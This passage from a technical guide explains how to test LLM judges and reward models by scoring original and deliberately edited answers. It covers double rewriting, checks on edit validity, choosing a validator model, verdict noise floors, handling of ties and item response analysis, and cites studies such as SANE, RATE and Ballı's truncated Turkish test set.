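Scores should fall as errors increase, so −1 would be perfect. The fairest comparison is for Llama 3.3 70B, which was used both as a judge and in the claim-by-claim method. Its figures as a judge were −0.74 and −0.86, so the claim-by-claim method did better with the same model.

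However, the test suits the RAGAS score, which depends on how many claims match the reference, because each level falsifies roughly another fifth of the facts. A judge model with a five-point rubric has no instruction to count errors, and the rubric's description of a 2 mentions "multiple factual inaccuracies", which could fit several of the levels. The correlations therefore partly measure whether an evaluator adds up errors the way the pipeline does.

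The 2026 version of the paper expands the discussion of related work but reports the same experiments as a 2025 workshop paper. All six judges were open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the judge models of late 2026.

### Changing the source instead of the answer

Any edit to an answer may alter its style a little. If the criterion is faithfulness, the tester can avoid this by editing the source instead. The answer then stays the same, so a difference in style can't explain a difference in score.

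*Eval-Pair Matrix* contains most of what this test needs, although Selvam and Ghosh were studying whether judge models are lenient towards answers from the same model. For each of 300 questions, a language model picked one claim the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated it. One set of passages reported that attendance in the WNBA, the women's basketball league, rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the edited passages changed this to 35%.

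GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the edited passages. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages, without seeing the edited ones. Selvam and Ghosh found no clear sign that judges were lenient toward their own answers. Judges caught planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other two judges did (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7). To turn this into a before-and-after test, a tester would also have to score each answer against the edited passages, where the answer should score well.

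Errors made this way read naturally because the model writing the answer is given no figure other than 35% and builds the whole answer around it. But the method doesn't reliably produce the error. Only 437 of the 897 usable answers simply adopted the planted claim. Many of the others refused, avoided the altered detail or gave both values. On questions whose edits had passed all of the researchers' checks, when an answer adopted the claim, the judge models flagged it 85% of the time.

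A freshly written answer can also contain errors that the tester didn't plant. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 cases in which a judge model flagged an answer that seemed to have avoided the false claim. None was a clear false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found another real error. The "good" answer in a pair therefore needs its own check. Editing can also be laborious, because the same fact may appear in several passages. The median was two passages per question, but one question needed changes to 14.

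### Surface edits a script can make

A script can make some surface edits without changing the original wording. It can put a phrase in bold, swap the order of two answers, wrap an answer in quotation marks as Wu and colleagues did, or add a fixed sentence such as "I hope this helps." The tester has to check the added sentence against the criterion only once per task, because it is always the same.

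Layout changes are nearly as safe, but they sometimes change the meaning. Numbering a list can suggest that the order matters, and stripping the formatting from 10² gives 102. Removing the indentation from a Python program will usually break it, so a script that changes layout should leave code and formulas alone.

Other surface features can't be changed by copying, because making an answer longer, plainer or less confident takes new wording. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) measures how strongly a panel of judge models responds to surface features, then gives less weight to scores that move with them. Scripts add markup and swap the order of answers, while a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes the edits that need new wording, such as removing redundancy without changing the claims, numbers or sentiment.

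*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to training reward models. Its surface edits shorten redundant text, standardise headings and lists, remove repetition and summaries, and tone down polished or formulaic phrasing. Only the changes to headings and lists look simple enough for a script to make.

### Why a rewriter changes too much

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and illustrates each with an edited answer about exercise. The example for length starts from "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version adds jogging and cycling, at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. It also weakens the claim by saying that people "may experience" the benefits.

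The edit was meant to change only length, but it also changed how much information the answer contains and how technical and confident it sounds. If an evaluator prefers the longer version, any of these changes could be the reason. Some could be good reasons, since a reader might well find the 30-minute figure useful.

Rewriters also fix errors they were not asked to fix. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had asked it to change, despite instructions to change nothing else. This matters most when the original texts contain many typos. If a reward model penalizes typos, almost any rewrite of a badly typed answer will score higher, and the tester may attribute the gain to the feature the rewrite was supposed to change.

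Adding more pairs averages out random variation in the scores, but it doesn't correct for a rewriter that fixes typos in every text, because that shifts every comparison in the same direction. Asking the rewriter for a narrower change can help. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether the feature applies to the response and finds the text that shows it, then asks for a rewrite guided by that evidence. This works better for a feature confined to one sentence, such as a compliment to the user, than for length or tone, which depend on the whole answer.

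### Rewriting twice

The rewriter will make unwanted changes, so RATE is designed to put the same ones on both sides of the comparison. The rewriter changes the feature, then changes it back in its own output. The tester compares the scores of these two rewrites and ignores the score of the original.

Suppose the original is short and untidy and scores b. Length adds L to the score, and the rewriter's tidying adds t. The three scores are then:

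- original (short, untidy): b
- first rewrite (long, tidy): b + L + t
- second rewrite (short, tidy): b + t

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives L + t, the effect of length plus the effect of tidying. Comparing the two rewrites gives only L.

Reber and colleagues tested GPT-4o's edits on a feature that should have no effect on a film review's score, whether it begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these, beginning "It wsa great", a score of −7.6. GPT-4o was asked only to make the review begin with a consonant, but it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then changed the opening back to "It was great", without restoring the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The vowel therefore made no difference, although comparing only the first two scores would suggest that it lowered the score by two points.

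Another review, which had no added typos, began "My girlfriend". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend", which also changed the facts. The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts that Reber and colleagues compared contained the unwanted "ex-". Over the whole dataset, the estimate from one rewrite became less accurate as they added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

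The table shows the same arithmetic for length. The paper lists eight randomly sampled answers from a question-and-answer forum with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM, and the table uses four of them. Each effect is the longer text's score minus the shorter text's score.

| Answer (original length) | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
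|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games (short) | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | +0.03790 | +0.00726 |
| Solid-state drives (short) | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | +0.03969 | +0.01027 |
| The website Digg (long) | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | +0.02379 | −0.00342 |
| Bombing a hurricane (long) | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | +0.00094 | +0.00544 |

The original answer about shooter games was written in lower-case fragments. Its score rose by 0.03790 when GPT-4o made it longer, but the second rewrite, which shortened it again, still scored 0.03064 more than the original. About four-fifths of the apparent reward for length therefore came from other changes. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimated effect of length is 0.0188 with one rewrite and 0.0020 with two. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's response to length, but they show how much a rewriter's habits can add to the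 estimate. On full datasets, Reber and colleagues concluded that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones that differ in other ways.

The proof that the method gives the right average effect depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit. Fixing typos meets this condition if GPT-4o fixes them both when lengthening and when shortening. Adding facts probably doesn't, because a rewriter that lengthens the exercise answer will add the 30 minutes and the jogging, and will probably remove them when it shortens the answer again. The extra facts are then in only one of the two texts, so double rewriting counts their effect as an effect of length.

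The other assumption is that the effects are additive. If a reward model penalised typos more heavily in long answers than in short ones, L and t would not be separate quantities and the subtraction would not isolate either. Reber and colleagues show that the method is sure to work under these assumptions, but they don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

The feature also has to make sense for the text. One response in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted clothes to be the same size or perfectly square when folded, which has no real sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They looked for such cases by eye and used only datasets in which the feature made sense throughout.

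Double rewriting corrects the average effect, but the false reaction rate counts individual pairs. In the full set of eight answers, the two-rewrite effect was positive five times and negative three times. If an evaluator's positive and negative reactions cancel out, its average effect can be near zero even though it changes many scores by more than the tolerance. A tester can use the two rewrites as the pair and count the reactions, but each rewrite may contain accidental changes, and these cancel only over many pairs.

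The same precaution is useful for damaging edits. If a model polishes the prose while inserting a wrong date, the polish may raise the score enough to hide the drop that the date should have caused. The EURECOM pipeline partly avoids this because A0 is itself a model's paraphrase of the reference answer, so A0 and A1 have both been through a rewriter. Comparing A1 with the original reference would mix the effect of the errors with the effect of the paraphrase.

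## Checking that each edit did what it was meant to do

Scripts sometimes fail to make the intended edit, and language models sometimes make changes nobody asked for, so the tester has to check the edited pairs before relying on any result. An invalid pair still gets two scores, and the tester can't tell from the scores alone that it is invalid.

### Three conditions for a valid case

Suppose a tester plans to replace a person's name in each answer with someone else's and expects the score to fall. That relation makes sense if the score measures accuracy but not if it measures politeness, since a wrong name is no ruder than the right one. Every politeness test case that relies on the relation is invalid from the start.

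Even if the relation fits the criterion, the edited text must contain the intended change. A language model asked to replace the name in "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" might return the sentence unchanged or write "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", which refers to the same person.

The metamorphic relation also has to hold for the particular text being edited. If a model changes "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" to "Pierre Curie won a Nobel Prize", it has swapped the name as the tester asked, but the sentence is still true because the couple shared in the 1903 physics prize. Cho and colleagues describe the same problem with synonyms. Changing "tallest" to "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may justify a higher sentiment score.

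Ludwick and Hsiao turn these conditions into a calculation. They call a type of edit, together with its expected effect on the score, a recipe. Let A mean that the recipe fits the criterion, Z that the text carries the edit, and I that the expected relation holds for this text. A case is valid (J) when all three are true, so

Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, Pr(Z | A) is the share of cases that carry the edit among those whose recipe fits. The table gives the published values for SANE, which is Ludwick and Hsiao's system for generating tests, and for the Judge Reliability Harness, which has a fixed list of tests.

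| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe fits the criterion, Pr(A) | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Text carries the edit, Pr(Z given A) | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Relation holds for the text, Pr(I given A and Z) | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Case is valid, Pr(J) | 0.568 | 0.606 |

For SANE, about 57% of the possible cases were usable (0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57). Of the 133 recipes, 108 fitted, which at ten cases each gave 1,080 cases out of a possible 1,330. About 765 of the 1,080 carried the edit, and about 755 of those also met the last condition.

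Nearly three in ten of the texts written for a fitting recipe lacked the intended edit, and this was the biggest loss. The last factor is so close to 1 that it may be inflated. The language model that judged whether the relation held for each text was shown the relation, which may have encouraged it to agree. It would be safer to ask the model how the score should change, if at all, without showing it the relation, and then compare its answer with the recipe.

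### How SANE writes and validates its tests

SANE starts with six general requirements for any scorer, including monotonicity, robustness and calibration. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 reads the scorer's written specification, its code and some typical inputs. It lists the abilities the scorer needs, works out what the requirements imply for each ability, and writes recipes and then test cases. The daycare-room insult, for example, tests whether a toxicity scorer can recognise an insult without swear words.

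GPT-5.2 then acts as the validator, first judging whether each recipe fits the scorer's specification. For recipes that pass, it looks at ten cases and judges separately whether each text contains the edit and whether the relation holds. Each judgement is the majority of three GPT-5.2 votes. If at least six of the ten cases are valid, the recipe and its valid cases become a "validated family".

Ludwick and Hsiao ran SANE and the Judge Reliability Harness on scorers for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 to generate text and worked from the same 1,200 examples, drawn from summaries of news, interviews and meetings. SANE produced 77 validated families and the Harness 21. SANE produced more because it proposed more recipes. The share of candidates that became validated families was similar, at about 58% for SANE and 60% for the Harness.

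The lead also depends on how many invalid cases a family may contain. When Ludwick and Hsiao required all ten cases in a family to be valid, the counts fell to 22 and 14.

Of the validated families, 31 from SANE and ten from the Harness exposed at least one fault in a scorer. SANE found faults in all five scorers, while the Harness found none in the professionalism or toxicity scorers. However, each scorer ran only once per input, and one broken relation was enough for a family to count as exposing a fault. If chance broke the relation in 3% of cases, a family of ten would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The tolerance in the relations should absorb some of this noise, but repeated runs would show how much is left.

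The most persuasive result is that SANE's ranking of 11 judge models for faithfulness closely matches the ranking based on FaithBench, a collection of summaries that people have marked as faithful or unfaithful. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE's tests but 0.100, or almost no relationship, for the Harness's.

The gap may overstate the difference in quality between the tests. The SANE ranking used 165 cases and the Harness ranking used 55, so a single case changed a judge's pass rate on the Harness by almost two percentage points. Nearly all the judges also had high pass rates on the Harness, which left little room to separate them. Ludwick and Hsiao made this comparison only for faithfulness, so it doesn't support SANE's tests for the other four criteria.

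The main limitation is that no person checked the generated cases. The 57% comes from GPT-5.2's judgments of the cases, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

### What invalid cases do to the results

Suppose 15% of the edits in a damage test are harmless and the tester doesn't know it. A perfect evaluator lowers its score only for the other 85%, so the tester measures a detection rate of 85% and wrongly concludes that the evaluator misses about one error in seven.

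More generally, let v be the share of supposed damage that is real. Let D be the evaluator's detection rate on real damage, and F the share of harmless edits after which it lowers its score anyway. Then

measured detection rate = v × D + (1 − v) × F

The table applies this to three imaginary evaluators with v = 0.85.

| Evaluator | Detects real damage (D) | Reacts to harmless edits (F) | Measured detection rate |
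|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Oversensitive | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Misses three errors in ten | 70% | 0% | 60% |

The oversensitive evaluator scores higher than the perfect one because the test counts marking down harmless edits as correct. Invalid cases can therefore rank evaluators in the wrong order as well as lower their scores.

Faulty edits don't always change how evaluators rank. If every evaluator reacts to harmless edits equally often, the second term of the formula is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change. So SANE's close match with FaithBench is evidence that SANE's pass rates rank judges well, but only weak evidence that its individual cases are valid.

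Surface tests have the opposite problem. If 10% of the supposed surface edits introduce errors, a perfect evaluator will have a false reaction rate of 10%, while one that ignores accuracy altogether could have a rate of 0% and look better.

Rerunning a test won't remove invalid cases. Cho and colleagues reran failures nine more times and compared the ones they had checked by hand. Among failures that came from a bad edit to the input, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine faults. One bad edit was meant to introduce a harmless typo but turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. An edit like this damages the question in every run, so a failure that repeats reliably may be a fault in the test.

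### A test set cut off after five tokens

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how far an error like this can go before anyone notices. The study tested whether judge models could tell a faithful answer from a false one in Turkish and English. DeepSeek wrote both answers in each Turkish pair from a passage of text, and the English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval.

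One of the judges, GLM-5.2, seemed to have trouble with DeepSeek's Turkish answers in particular. It picked the faithful answer in 96% of the English pairs but only 64% of the Turkish ones. This 32-point gap first appeared with 50 Turkish pairs and remained with 500, when the confidence interval for the Turkish figure was 60% to 68%. One possible explanation was the training data, which technical reports on the GLM models describe as mostly Chinese and English. But when Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%.

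The cause was a five-token output limit. The program set this limit for the judges because they only had to output "A" or "B", but DeepSeek's answers went through the same function and were limited too. Gemini's answers went through different code without the limit.

When Ballı finally read the DeepSeek texts, none of the supposed false answers was usable. Of these, 81% were the start of a pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "Of course", cut off before any content. Another 12% were identical to the faithful answer, so the judges had no way to choose correctly, and the rest were other fragments.

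Ballı raised the token limit for writing answers to 300 and told DeepSeek to leave out introductory phrases. The share of usable false answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM's accuracy rose to 100%. Every effect that had seemed to depend on the language or on the model writing the answers disappeared.

A second of Ballı's results, on whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it, changed but did not disappear. DeepSeek, as a judge, chose the bulleted version 43% of the time with Turkish answers of one or two words and 81% of the time with answers of 16 words or more. The longer answers came from Gemini, so length may not fully explain the difference, but the truncated set clearly misrepresented the preference.

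On the broken set, the majority vote of the three judges picked the faithful answer in 96% of the pairs, so a tester who looked only at the majority vote would have had little reason to investigate.

Ballı argues that a tester can mechanically check the edits a script makes to a correct answer, by comparing the two texts, but has no such check for false answers that a model writes freely. To demonstrate this, Ballı used a script that was supposed to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but made it skip 20 of them without reporting it. Comparing the strings identified all 20.

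This is right about scripts, but simple checks on generated text are more useful than it implies. The same string comparison would have caught the 12% of false answers that were copies, and a word count would have caught the rest. Ballı had already found that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's, and had partly attributed GLM's trouble to this difference, but nobody had decided in advance what length would count as a fault.

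### Comparing the texts automatically

The tester should therefore set the limits before seeing any scores and let a script apply them to every pair. The script needs to check at least these things:

- **Whether the text changed.** An edited text that is identical to the original is always invalid, and so is an empty or truncated one.
- **Length.** The script compares each pair and also the average for each generator, language and type of edit. If damaged answers are ten words shorter than the originals on average, an evaluator that rewards length will appear to detect the damage.
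- **Format.** Headings, bullets, bold type and code blocks should match unless the edit was meant to change them.
- **Changed spans.** A word-by-word comparison shows where the texts differ. For the Suez Canal answer, the only difference should be that 1869 became 1889. For a surface edit, names, numbers and negations should be the same in both texts, apart from harmless differences such as "2" and "two".

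*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) studies small spelling-level changes to French test questions. It counts a variant as invalid if the edit adds, deletes or moves a whole word, changes a number, or deletes letters that express negation.

The tester can send pairs that break a rule to a person or back to the generator. Regenerating only the rejected pairs will skew the final set towards texts that are easy to edit. The tester should report how many pairs each check removed. None of these checks would catch the sentence about Pierre Curie, because its length, format and changed span are all as planned.

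### Human review of a sample

Someone has to read each original alongside its edited version to catch errors of meaning. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked all their edits by hand, but most testers will be able to check only a sample.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts from every combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating anything. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty text with confidence C is

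n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To be 99% sure of seeing at least one faulty text, a tester needs to read 13 texts if 30% are faulty, 29 if 15% are, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Reading 20 texts is a good way to catch a broken pipeline, but it can miss that 15% of the edits meant to damage a text did no harm, which would be enough to lower a perfect evaluator's score to 85%. Finding one faulty text also doesn't tell the tester how common such texts are.

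In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. They filtered the edits with automatic checks and a model validator, then read 40 of those that passed. They judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. That puts validity at 82.5%, but with only 40 edits the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 91%.

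The best reviewing system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. Some of the edits it missed probably weren't errors, but the audit can't be used to estimate how many because it sampled each type of error equally. The doubtful edits were mostly changed numbers and false empirical claims. Changed numbers count as small mathematical edits, of which the system caught only 47%, so that figure in particular may be too low.

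Reviewers should see the two texts in random order, without knowing which is the original, what the edit was meant to do or how the evaluator scored them. They should say which text is worse on the criterion, or that neither is, and note any other important difference. The tester then compares their answers with what each edit was meant to do. The sample should also include pairs on which the evaluator passed, because removing invalid pairs only from the failures would inflate its pass rate.

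*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark of judge models for research agents, provides a good example of how to review damaging edits. For every pair, two annotators checked that the edited version contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. The check on the original is easy to forget, but an evaluator has no reason to prefer the original if it already contains the fault. The annotators practised on a separate sample first and settled disagreements by discussion.

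The tester should report how often reviewers agreed before any discussion, using a statistic that corrects for chance, because two reviewers who each passed 95% of pairs at random would agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for the annotators in *Time to REFLECT* but 0.113 for the evaluators of the EURECOM pipeline. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, all three reviewers agreed on 98% of 420 variants, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works for more than two reviewers, was 0.969. Detailed pass and fail rules probably helped, and small spelling changes are easier to judge than explanations of Korean history.

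High agreement means that the reviewers applied the same standard, but they can agree perfectly that half of the edits are bad. The report on a test should give both the level of agreement and the share of edits that the reviewers judged good.

### Choosing a model validator

A model validator can check every pair, which people usually can't. But if it makes the same mistakes as the evaluator under test, it will remove the cases that the evaluator would have failed.

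Suppose a test has 100 damaging edits, and the evaluator misses 20 of them because it labels their false claims as true. A validator that makes similar errors labels the claims in 12 of those 20 edits as true, so it rejects those edits as harmless. The evaluator's measured detection rate then rises from 80% to 91% (80 of 88). If the validator had wrongly rejected 12 edits at random, it would have removed mostly edits that the evaluator detected, and the rate would have stayed at about 80%.

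The validator should therefore come from a different model family than the evaluator. It should also differ from the generator's family, since a model that wrote a bad edit may not see what is wrong with it. Ludwick and Hsiao used models from different families, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, to write and check the cases. They kept both models out of the 11 judges they ranked, but other models from the same families may have been included. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini to write errors and Claude to check them, but also tested other Gemini and Claude models. They acknowledge that the planted errors may lean towards mistakes that language models notice easily.

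Using a model from a different family helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

Coming from the same company raised this figure by only two percentage points, and accuracy had a larger effect. The regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. In a second dataset, of 349 models, coming from the same company added seven points and higher accuracy added about five. The models were answering exam questions, which is a different task from checking edits, but we can't assume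 that strong models from rival companies make independent errors.

Adding more votes has the same weakness. If GPT-5.2 made random slips on 10% of its judgements, a majority of three votes would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it misunderstood the criterion, all three votes would usually be wrong together. A panel of different models may not fix this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some overlap even in confident errors. In an exploratory comparison on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six wrong.

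The tester can make the validator's task easier by showing it the original text, the edited text and a reliable source. The validator then has to detect that 1889 contradicts the source, which takes less knowledge than remembering when the canal opened. The tester can use the human sample to measure the validator's remaining errors, provided the sample includes both rejected and accepted pairs. If people find that many of the rejected edits were subtle but real errors, removing them has made the test too easy, and they should be restored.

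## Running the test and scoring the results

Once the pairs are checked, the tester can run the evaluator on them. Most judge models change some verdicts even when the input stays the same, so the tester has to measure how often that happens before attributing a changed verdict to an edit.

### Collecting the scores

If the evaluator scores one answer at a time, the tester sends the original and the edited text in separate calls with the same instructions and settings. Each call starts a new conversation. Otherwise the judge model can compare the two texts, which makes the error easier to spot.

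Calls to score the originals and the edits should go out in one random order, because the provider may update the model partway through. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had several judge models score the same answers to MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 out of 10 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. If Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 after the originals were scored but before the edits were, the edits would appear to lower scores by about 0.7 points on average, even if they had no effect.

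Some calls will return no usable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hit the token limit before reaching a verdict. Requiring a fixed output format with a verdict field almost eliminated the problem. The tester should report missing verdicts separately, because recording them as "no change" would lower both the detection rate and the false reaction rate.

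### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the evaluator changes its verdict when given the same input again. Testers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. This reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

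Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on the same comparisons. Of these, 5,000 came from Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer, and 8,050 came from AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts. A win and a tie count as different verdicts.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
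|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The judges' noise floors differ so much that a tester can't use one model's noise floor for another. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and the study didn't establish why identical inputs got different verdicts. The suspected causes involve how providers serve models, such as tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the hardware is processing.

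The noise is also concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, which were probably close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A subtle damaging edit also produces a close call, because the two texts are nearly identical, so an edit test may be much noisier than the benchmark. The tester should therefore measure the noise floor on the test's own texts.

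*Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a usable routine of ten repeats at temperature 0, ten more with a random string added to the prompt, and one run with the order of the two arguments swapped. For leading models, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed across the repeats. The random string helps because a provider may store replies and return the same one again, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is.

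Published flip rates are not always comparable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If a judge splits nine to one over ten runs, this flip rate is 10%, but the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 20% (9 of 45). Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI models on 29 questions. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs and set the temperature to 1, so the figure includes the effect of order and is not a noise floor.

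The tester can interpret the false reaction rate by comparing it with the noise floor. If a judge changes 5% of its pass-or-fail verdicts on identical reruns and 7% after surface edits, most of the changes after surface edits would have happened without them.

For scores, the noise determines the tolerance ε. If repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of σ, and the tester averages k runs of each version, then about 95% of the differences due to noise alone will be smaller than

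ε = 1.96 × σ × √(2/k)

With σ = 0.5, the tolerance is 1.39 points for single runs, 0.62 for averages of five and 0.44 for averages of ten. With single runs, a one-point drop on one answer could therefore be noise rather than an effect of the edit. Even with the right tolerance, noise alone will push the score change over it for about 5% of surface edits.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. In Yagubyan's data, where the two answers were deliberately close in quality, the majority verdict needed 11 runs to match the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time. But repeating the test doesn't correct a consistent error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay-scoring judges gave highly repeatable scores, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way.

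Repeats don't count as new cases, so twenty edits scored ten times each are still twenty edits. When Ayyagari separated the sources of uncertainty in the model rankings, the limited number of prompts mattered much more than the judge's noise. After the first few repeats, a tester will usually learn more by using the remaining budget for new edits.

### Order and ties

In a pairwise test, the tester runs each pair in both orders. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. Ayyagari found no such effect when swapping the answers to 80 prompts, and the same model won every time. But those answers came from a stronger and a weaker model and differed much more than an original and its edited copy do, so the difference in quality may have outweighed any effect of order.

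The strictest rule counts a detection only when the judge picks the original in both orders. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. If the tester uses a single random order, both score about 50%. The report should state the chance level, because a 40% detection rate is well above chance under the strict rule but below chance with a single random order.

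The tester must also decide how to score ties before seeing the results. A tie is the right answer after a surface edit, but in a damage test it is a miss, since the evaluator didn't rank the original higher. If the evaluator picks the original in one order and declares a tie in the other, the tester could reasonably count that as a miss or as half a detection.

The way ties are counted can affect the result more than the choice of evaluator does. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared the scores that judge models gave to preferred and rejected answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. It agreed with the preferences 50.1% of the time if ties counted as disagreement, and 92.6% if they counted as agreement.

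### Small damage on a coarse scale

Ties are common because judge models usually give whole numbers and bunch them near the top of the scale. For example, a judge model might have a 70% chance of giving an original answer an 8 and a 30% chance of giving it a 9. After the tester adds a small error to the answer, the chances might be 70% for an 8 and 30% for a 7. The most likely score is 8 both times, so a tester who records only that score sees no change, even though the average score falls from 8.3 to 7.7.

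*TrustJudge* (2025) uses this argument to support recording the average score, which a tester can calculate if the provider reveals the probability of each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average consistently gave more accurate judgements than the most likely score, which produced the most ties. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, because nearly all the probability was then on one number.

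If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the tester can estimate the average score by running the judge many times at a temperature above zero. Temperature 0 gives less noise, but in this example the judge would give both texts an 8 almost every time, so repeated runs wouldn't reveal the difference. Scores at temperature 1 are noisier, but their average can reflect small damage, so several runs at temperature 1 may be better than one at temperature 0 for detecting small errors, provided the tester also measures the noise floor at temperature 1.

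A pairwise choice avoids this rounding, but it can suggest a difference where there is hardly any. In Yagubyan's study, the two answers' scores differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale of 1 to 10. The judges still picked winners, and some of those picks changed from run to run.

### Item response analysis

A change in scores can come from the judge or from the mix of answers it happened to grade. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a method from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam. They assume that each answer j has a hidden quality θⱼ. With a given wording p of the grading prompt, the probability that the judge gives the answer at least score k is

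P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination αₚ is how sharply that chance rises around the threshold. An answer half a point above the threshold has a 73% chance of scoring k or more if αₚ = 2, but only a 56% chance if αₚ = 0.5.

The researchers edited the grading prompt, not the answers. They introduced typos, line breaks or synonyms, then estimated α and β for each wording while keeping each answer's θ the same across all of them. From this they calculated two figures:

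- **Prompt consistency.** They measured how much θ varied among answers with the same score, then how much that variation differed between wordings. A coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10 counted as consistent.
- **Marginal reliability.** This is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers and not uncertainty in the estimates. They required at least 0.70.

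None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4o met both for three of the four criteria but not for coherence, where its consistency figure was 0.29. These figures are rough because each comes from only four wordings.

The method can also help in choosing a rating scale. For three criteria in a dialogue dataset, marginal reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 with a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

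The analysis estimates the hidden "quality" from the judge's own scores, though, so a judge that reliably measures polish would look just as good as one that reliably measures accuracy. In a clear case of this among image judges, Choi and colleagues found marginal reliability between 0.80 and 0.96 but almost no correlation between the judges' scores and human scores. The analysis can therefore rule out an erratic judge, but the tester still needs damaging edits to find out what a steady judge is measuring.

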